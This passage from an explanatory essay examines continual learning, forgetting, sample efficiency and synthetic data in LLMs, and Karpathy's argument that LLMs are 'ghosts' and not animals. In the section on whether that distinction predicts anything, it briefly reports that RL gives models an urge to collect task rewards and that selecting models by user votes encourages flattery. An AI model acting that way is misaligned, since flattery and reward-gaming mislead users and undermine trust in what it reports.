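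The way a model is trained on new facts greatly affects how much it remembers. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small model twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. When they trained it on repeated statements of each fact, it later answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%. Whether the model kept an old fact depended mainly on how it learned the later ones. Some of the forgetting was a failure to use knowledge the model still had. When it failed every question about a fact, it typically still gave the statement of that fact much of the extra probability it had gained in training.

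In the same experiment, on-policy self-distillation retained 27% to 31%, depending on the version, less than plain fine-tuning on varied examples. *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation* (2026), a set of slides, reports no catastrophic forgetting when a model uses the method to learn from demonstrations. Learning a long series of separate facts is evidently harder, and closer to what a job requires.

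Charles O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described the same difficulty in the September discussion. His example of success was the coding company Cursor, which evaluates a new version of its Composer model every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. But Zhang reports him as saying that when developers make small updates for a single company or task, both supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of updates. RL preserves old abilities better because it changes the weights so little, but this also means it adds little new knowledge.

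Millidge called this a tension between plasticity and stability. A model that trains indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, so developers train a new base. He, O'Neill and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expected new versions to arrive weekly, then daily, then hourly. At that point, they thought, continual learning would be solved. Javed would probably disagree. He counts Cursor's updates as continual learning but objects that they pool data from many users. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

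Other researchers are more optimistic about forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes it to drift away from the pretraining data and finds that a model with enough capacity can largely prevent it by also training on text it generated itself. Most of the experiments trained models with 46 million weights or fewer on a single new task.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He would give every weight its own step size, which determines how far one example can move it, and have the network learn those step sizes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would leave most knowledge unchanged. In the next couple of years, he hopes to combine this with continual backprop, a method that keeps adding new units with random weights so that the network does not lose its ability to learn. Javed says that nobody could simply add these algorithms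 to an existing LLM, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He disagrees here with Patel, who thinks there may be "relatively straightforward ways" to build continual learning on top of LLMs. Javed accepts pretraining ("We can do as much pre-training as we want") but objects that learning stops afterwards.

A result from November 2026 supports Patel's side a little. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights inspect itself, write code to change its weights and test the result, with no further training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edit reduced the model's tendency to keep generating text until it ran out of tokens. In one case, it had repeated the same sentence 549 times. The model repaired itself, but each session started again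 from the original weights, so it did not build up knowledge from one session to the next.

### Sample efficiency

In the June essay, Patel puts LLMs at about a millionth of human sample efficiency during training. He uses this to explain why models had improved more slowly at operating ordinary software and websites than at writing code. A program can check both kinds of task, but a developer can have a thousand agents practise on identical copies of a code repository, whereas Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Patel calls the property that the Amazon task lacks "grindability". Developers can build copies of websites, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

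Learning on the job requires sample efficiency because a job may provide few examples to learn from. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits users will accept. A magazine editor might make only a few dozen corrections in a week. A human assistant could learn a great deal from those, but a model could not with current methods of updating its weights.

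Patel's more speculative remedy is "dreaming", in which a model would build a simulation of its work and practise in it. He cites EfficientZero as a precedent, a program that could probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. It needed little real play because it simulated dozens of games for each step in the real one. Patel acknowledges that the world is much harder to simulate than a game.

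### Human data and synthetic data

Developers already supplement the limited supply of human text with synthetic data, which programs or other models generate. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this was "just a big mistake". Citing the big world hypothesis, he argues that a program that generates data can only produce a small and partly wrong world. For example, he could not learn from such a program what his interviewers were thinking or how a particular robot's motors would wear.

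Javed argued that synthetic data depends on people, because somebody has to decide which data is good. He asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the AI companies went on vacation. To train a drone that navigates by echolocation, he said, a company would first need experts who understood the problem. The interviewer replied that self-driving cars had learned well in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations whenever they didn't match the road, and that an agent should build and correct its own. That is close to what Patel means by dreaming, so he and Javed disagree mainly about whether people have to build the simulations.

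Synthetic data has nevertheless worked well so far. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a study he commissioned of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did, and the main improvements were in filtering and synthetic data. Patel adds that machine-learning researchers made these improvements without being experts in anything else. If so, an AI that could do machine-learning research could take over from Javed's vacationing engineers, though Sutton's objection that the world is larger than any simulation would still apply.

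### From a bottleneck to superintelligence by 2030

Patel's forecasts have changed more than his diagnosis. In a December 2025 essay, he argued that the labs' heavy spending on teaching models individual skills made little sense if human-like learning was close. He expected early forms of continual learning in 2026 but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. In June 2026, he described how continual learning might work by the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the base model would absorb what the AI had learned. Experience after release would then become the main source of progress.

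On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel wrote that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics and the argument that AI research is similar, in that it has many measurable goals and progress often comes from persistently combining known ideas. He had not concluded that LLMs could now learn on the job, but AI that automates this research could develop the abilities that current models lack. He also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in speed within a year and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

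Eleven days later, Patel repeated that weak learning limits today's models. He said GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He proposed measuring progress partly by how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. The new forecast also fits the end of his answer to Sutton, where he expected LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision.

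O'Neill doubts that automating research would lead to better learners. He distinguishes research with a clear, measurable goal from the open-ended kind that produces a new paradigm, and he is not sure that LLMs could find a fundamentally better learning method, however many of them worked on it. He expects AI to take five to ten years to surpass the best experts at all cognitive work, partly because so many tasks require continual learning. Schulman expects this to take three or four years.

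## Karpathy's argument that language models are a different kind of mind from animals

Karpathy accepts most of Sutton's description of LLMs. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, he writes that people shape these models at every stage by writing all the pretraining text, curating the fine-tuning examples, and choosing the mixture of RL environments. He also agrees that nobody has a single clean algorithm that could learn from experience alone. Sutton's ambition reminds him of Alan Turing's "child machine", which would learn by interacting with the world, and he says that finding such an algorithm would be a huge breakthrough. But he doubts that one exists, or that animals are evidence that it does.

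### Watching an action and being given it

Karpathy also agrees with Sutton that animals do not do supervised learning, although he calls the point subtle. Animals watch demonstrations, but nobody "teleoperates" them. Supervised training, by contrast, gives an LLM the exact output it should have produced. Sutton told Patel that LLMs learn from examples of what a person did in a given situation, with the implication that they should do the same. A young animal that watches its mother open a nut still has to work out the movements for itself, as does an apprentice who watches a hunter.

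The closest exception Karpathy can think of is a parent who holds a child's hand and guides a spoon to its mouth. The child feels its arm make the right movement, but the parent's muscles move the arm, so the child never receives the commands that its own brain would have to send. Karpathy doubts that the brain trains on the movement directly and suspects that this, too, is a kind of observation.

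Songbirds are a harder case. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song resembles it. The finch can compare its singing with the song it remembers, but it has to discover which muscle commands produce that sound. This counts as supervised learning if the term covers any correction towards an example, but not under Karpathy's narrower definition, which requires someone to supply the action itself.

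Karpathy compares learning at school to a pupil reading a worked solution and then trying the problem. The equivalent for an LLM would be to put the problem and the solution in its context window and give it a reward of 1 for a correct answer. He classes this as RL because the pupil reads the example and the reward applies to the pupil's own attempt. Some schooling doesn't fit this description. When a pupil learns a poem by heart, the text supplies the exact sequence of words to produce, and the pupil already knows how to pronounce them. This is very close to supervised fine-tuning if the actions are words, but not if they are muscle movements. Since an LLM's actions are words, the exception matters more when comparing LLMs with people than when comparing them with squirrels.

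Karpathy does not accept Sutton's alternative either. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that animals use very little RL, mostly for simple motor tasks, and that people do not use it to solve problems. An LLM may make a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, and RL reinforces every token of the successful ones, including any wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". He thinks a person would make far fewer attempts and then think about which parts had gone well. He does not explain in detail how people learn from this review, so his claim that it is not RL is still an intuition.

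### Go and the newborn zebra

People who believe that experience alone is enough usually cite AlphaZero and animals as examples. Karpathy thinks we can infer little about the real world from AlphaZero's success, because Go is a simple, closed environment. He calls it "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe".

Karpathy had seen the alternative, RL from scratch, fail at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that an agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses an enormous amount of computation and learns nothing. Developers now build such agents on top of LLMs. This is the problem Patel describes in his argument about early successes. The failure is evidence against RL from scratch when rewards are rare, but the project did not test an agent that also learns a transition model, as Sutton's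 would.

Karpathy objects to the animal example because animals do not start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. An untrained RL agent in its place would just twitch its muscles at random. Evolution must therefore have supplied most of the ability through the zebra's DNA. Karpathy thinks that much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, and that the rest is more like fine-tuning something already powerful.

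Karpathy argues that a neural network with billions of weights also needs a good starting point. Nobody is going to run evolution again to find one, but there are "mountains of internet documents" to train on, so he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution."

Karpathy's zebra example is a good reply to anyone who cites animals as proof that a blank learner can succeed, but it is a much weaker argument for training on human text. Zebras evolved the ability to run because variants that ran badly left fewer descendants, not because they were trained on recordings of other zebras. Sutton could reasonably claim this selection over millions of generations as a very long case of learning from experience. He also expects developers to copy what one agent has learned into the next, which would give later agents a prior, so only the earliest would have to start as blank as Karpathy fears.

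Karpathy chooses text for a practical reason. He told Patel that he has "a hard hat on" and wants to build useful things, and that imitating documents works. This justifies pretraining as engineering but does not show that text is the best starting point.

The zebra may also be a poor example in a dispute about intelligence. Later in the interview, Karpathy said that evolution can build in a behaviour only if the environment is predictable enough, and that people have to work things out after birth because the human environment was not. Patel added the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that intelligence evolves only in a narrow range of conditions, where a skill is worth learning but not so important that evolution writes it into the genes. On this account, a zebra does not need intelligence to run. Human infants, who take about a year to walk, fit Sutton's picture better.

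### What fits in a genome

Karpathy's post describes an animal's starting point as an "initialization encoded in the ATCGs of their DNA", as if evolution stored the weights of a brain much as a file stores the weights of an LLM. The human genome is too small for that. It has about 3.1 billion bases, each of which is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits. That comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Even a single bit for each would take

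10¹⁴ / (3.1 × 10⁹ × 2) ≈ 16,000

times as much information as the genome holds, before recording which neurons each synapse connects. The weights of Llama 3 70B, at 140 gigabytes, would fill about 180 genomes. DNA must therefore encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience, because a list of connections would not fit.

Patel made this objection to Karpathy in the interview, putting the genome at three gigabytes, its size at one byte per base. He argued that evolution seems closer to finding an algorithm that learns during the animal's lifetime. Karpathy agreed that there must be "some miraculous compression going on" and that DNA encodes learning algorithms. Patel replied that the analogy between evolution and pretraining seems to break down if evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge and pretraining supplies the knowledge itself.

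The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He and his colleagues simulated it by having a small artificial network generate the weights of a much larger one. The small network held far less information than those weights, yet the larger network could perform some tasks nearly as well as a fully trained network before it had any training of its own. Compact rules can evidently encode considerable innate ability, so the size of the genome does not refute the zebra example, though it does make a genome very different from a file of pretrained weights.

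Karpathy said Patel was right to push back, and separated two effects of pretraining. The model picks up knowledge, and it develops internal algorithms, such as those behind in-context learning. Only the second effect resembles what Patel says evolution provides. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly when a task differs from what is on the internet. For example, while he was writing nanochat, a small program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, coding models kept trying to add a standard component he had deliberately replaced with his own.

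Karpathy would like to strip most of the knowledge out of LLMs and keep the "cognitive core", which he guesses might need about a billion weights. Unlike people, an LLM can recite a random sequence after seeing it once or twice. Karpathy thinks people's poor memory forces them to look for general patterns. He is closer to Sutton here than his phrase "crappy evolution" suggests, since he too regards the stored human knowledge as partly a handicap, but he would still use human text to develop the core.

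Patel had noted another difference from evolution in his own essay. Evolution produced a reward-seeking agent that can also imitate when that is useful. LLM developers first make a pure imitator, then hope that enough RL will turn it into a coherent agent with goals. A model in pretraining therefore cannot choose whom to copy, as a child who already wants things can. It has to copy whatever its developers include, and Karpathy says that a random document from a laboratory's pretraining data is usually "total garbage". Patel admits that this reversed order may not work, but he does not think that arguments from first principles can show that it won't.

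### What Karpathy means by a ghost

Karpathy uses "ghost" to mean an LLM, viewed as a mind that began by imitating human documents. In his post, he describes ghosts as a "statistical distillation of humanity's documents" with a little further training, and as flawed copies of people. In the interview, he added that they are fully digital and that their training starts them at a different point in the space of possible intelligences.

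The ghost metaphor can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that LLMs have a different origin from animals, which Karpathy states without reservation and hardly anyone would dispute. A stronger claim is that they have a different pattern of abilities, which he makes explicitly in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025), where he describes an LLM as at once "a genius polymath" and a confused schoolchild. He leaves open the strongest claim, that LLMs will always be a different kind of mind. In his post, he says that further training might move ghosts towards animals, or that they might diverge further and remain permanently different.

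Different origins can still produce similar abilities. Karpathy gave Patel the example of ravens, which are extremely clever although the relevant parts of their brains are quite distinct from ours. He also said he expected LLMs and brains to "converge on a similar architecture cognitively". He compared the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to the brain's cortex and RL fine-tuning to the basal ganglia, and he asked what would correspond to the hippocampus. He warns against thinking of LLMs as animals, but he finds the comparison useful.

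Karpathy and Patel both compare LLMs to planes. Karpathy suggests that LLMs, which he calls ghosts, may be to animals what planes are to birds, meaning that they could stay unlike animals and still change the world. Patel compares ways of learning, with supervised learning as the plane and human cultural learning as the bird. He could be right even if Karpathy's ghosts eventually became much like animals, because different methods of learning can lead to similar minds. Neither comparison answers Sutton, who could say that every kind of intelligence depends on learning from consequences, just as planes and birds both depend on lift.

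The statistician Cosma Shalizi would object to calling an LLM a mind. In Three-Toed Sloth's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he adopts the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that LLMs are a "cultural technology" like writing or printing, "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". This view fits Karpathy's phrase "statistical distillation" at least as well as his word "ghost" does. It fits less well with what RL has added, because an agent that tries several proofs and keeps the one that works does more than retrieve information.

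### Whether the distinction predicts anything

Karpathy (2025), in *The space of minds*, argued that LLMs are a different kind of mind from animals, and that people who understand them well will be better at predicting them. He compared the pressures that shaped animals and LLMs. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world and among other animals, which favoured fear, status-seeking, curiosity and an understanding of others. LLMs first had to imitate text. In his account, RL then gave them an urge to guess what task they are in and collect its reward, and companies select versions that users like, which encourages flattery. Animals have to be competent at many things because failing at any important task may kill them. LLMs do not face that pressure, so Karpathy expects their abilities to be uneven, or "jagged".

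These are sensible expectations, but most of them follow from particular training methods. Anyone who knew that a company chose its models by users' votes would expect flattery, even without the comparison to ghosts. Jaggedness was also familiar before Karpathy wrote. One of his examples, that models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", has a simpler explanation, because a model receives the word as tokens rather than as separate letters.

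Karpathy's more useful prediction, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), is that models excel where a program can check the results and the laboratories care enough to train them. He attributed the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to pretraining. As an example of a remaining gap, he described a model that can reorganise 100,000 lines of code but tells someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Anyone can test this prediction by comparing how well models do on tasks that the laboratories train for and on similar tasks that the laboratories neglect.

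Particular weaknesses are a less reliable guide, because they can disappear quickly. In October 2025, Karpathy found coding agents of little use for nanochat and dismissed much of their work as "slop". In December, he noticed that he could not remember when he had last corrected one. In April 2026, he still could not get a model to simplify microGPT, his attempt at the shortest possible program for training an LLM. He saw no fundamental obstacle and thought the labs had not trained for it yet.

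RL has made LLMs learn more like Sutton says animals do. Karpathy wrote at the end of 2025 that RLVR had taken up much of the computation that laboratories had meant for pretraining, so models stayed about the same size but went through much longer RL runs. During these runs, the models developed ways of breaking problems into steps and recovering from mistakes. They had to find these methods by trial and error, because nobody knew which reasoning would work best for an LLM, so developers could hardly have taught it by example.

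RLVR has not clearly made language models more like animals. It improves abilities most near the tasks that laboratories can check, so by Karpathy's account it has made models more jagged. It has not given them bodies or a need to survive, and their weights are still fixed between training runs. In his 2026 talk, Karpathy still described LLMs as pretraining with RL "bolted on top". Much more RL of this kind could make a model better at mathematics without making it more like an animal.

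Karpathy later claimed less for the distinction. When he was asked in that talk why it mattered, he replied, "I don't know if the framing has direct practical power", and called it a little philosophical. His one concrete example was that yelling at a model will not make it work better or worse. Otherwise he recommended being suspicious of these systems and experimenting to learn what they can do.

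### What he would borrow from animals

Karpathy still thinks that animals are worth learning from, and that the bitter lesson is correct but an ideal to pursue and perhaps never reach. He holds both views with "double digit percent uncertainty" and welcomes work by people who disagree. He also thinks Sutton is right to challenge LLM researchers, who may be putting too much effort into improving current methods and benchmark scores and too little into looking for new ideas.

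Karpathy suggests intrinsic motivation, fun, curiosity, empowerment, self-play among several agents, and culture. Empowerment usually means a drive to gain influence over what happens next. A curious agent would have its own reasons to explore, so it would depend less on tasks that people design. Sutton's agent already has a similar reward for understanding its environment better.

Karpathy explained self-play and culture in more detail to Patel. In self-play, one LLM would invent increasingly difficult problems for another to solve, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. For culture, he imagined an LLM writing a book for other LLMs to read. Patel mentioned an argument by the researcher Quintin Pope that people needed tens of thousands of years to begin accumulating knowledge across generations, whereas LLMs don't need that time because developers can train new models on what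 others have produced. Karpathy agreed that LLMs inherit human culture, but saw no equivalent culture that they build for themselves. He thought the models of October 2025 were too immature for that and called them "savant kids", with perfect memories but little idea of what they were doing.
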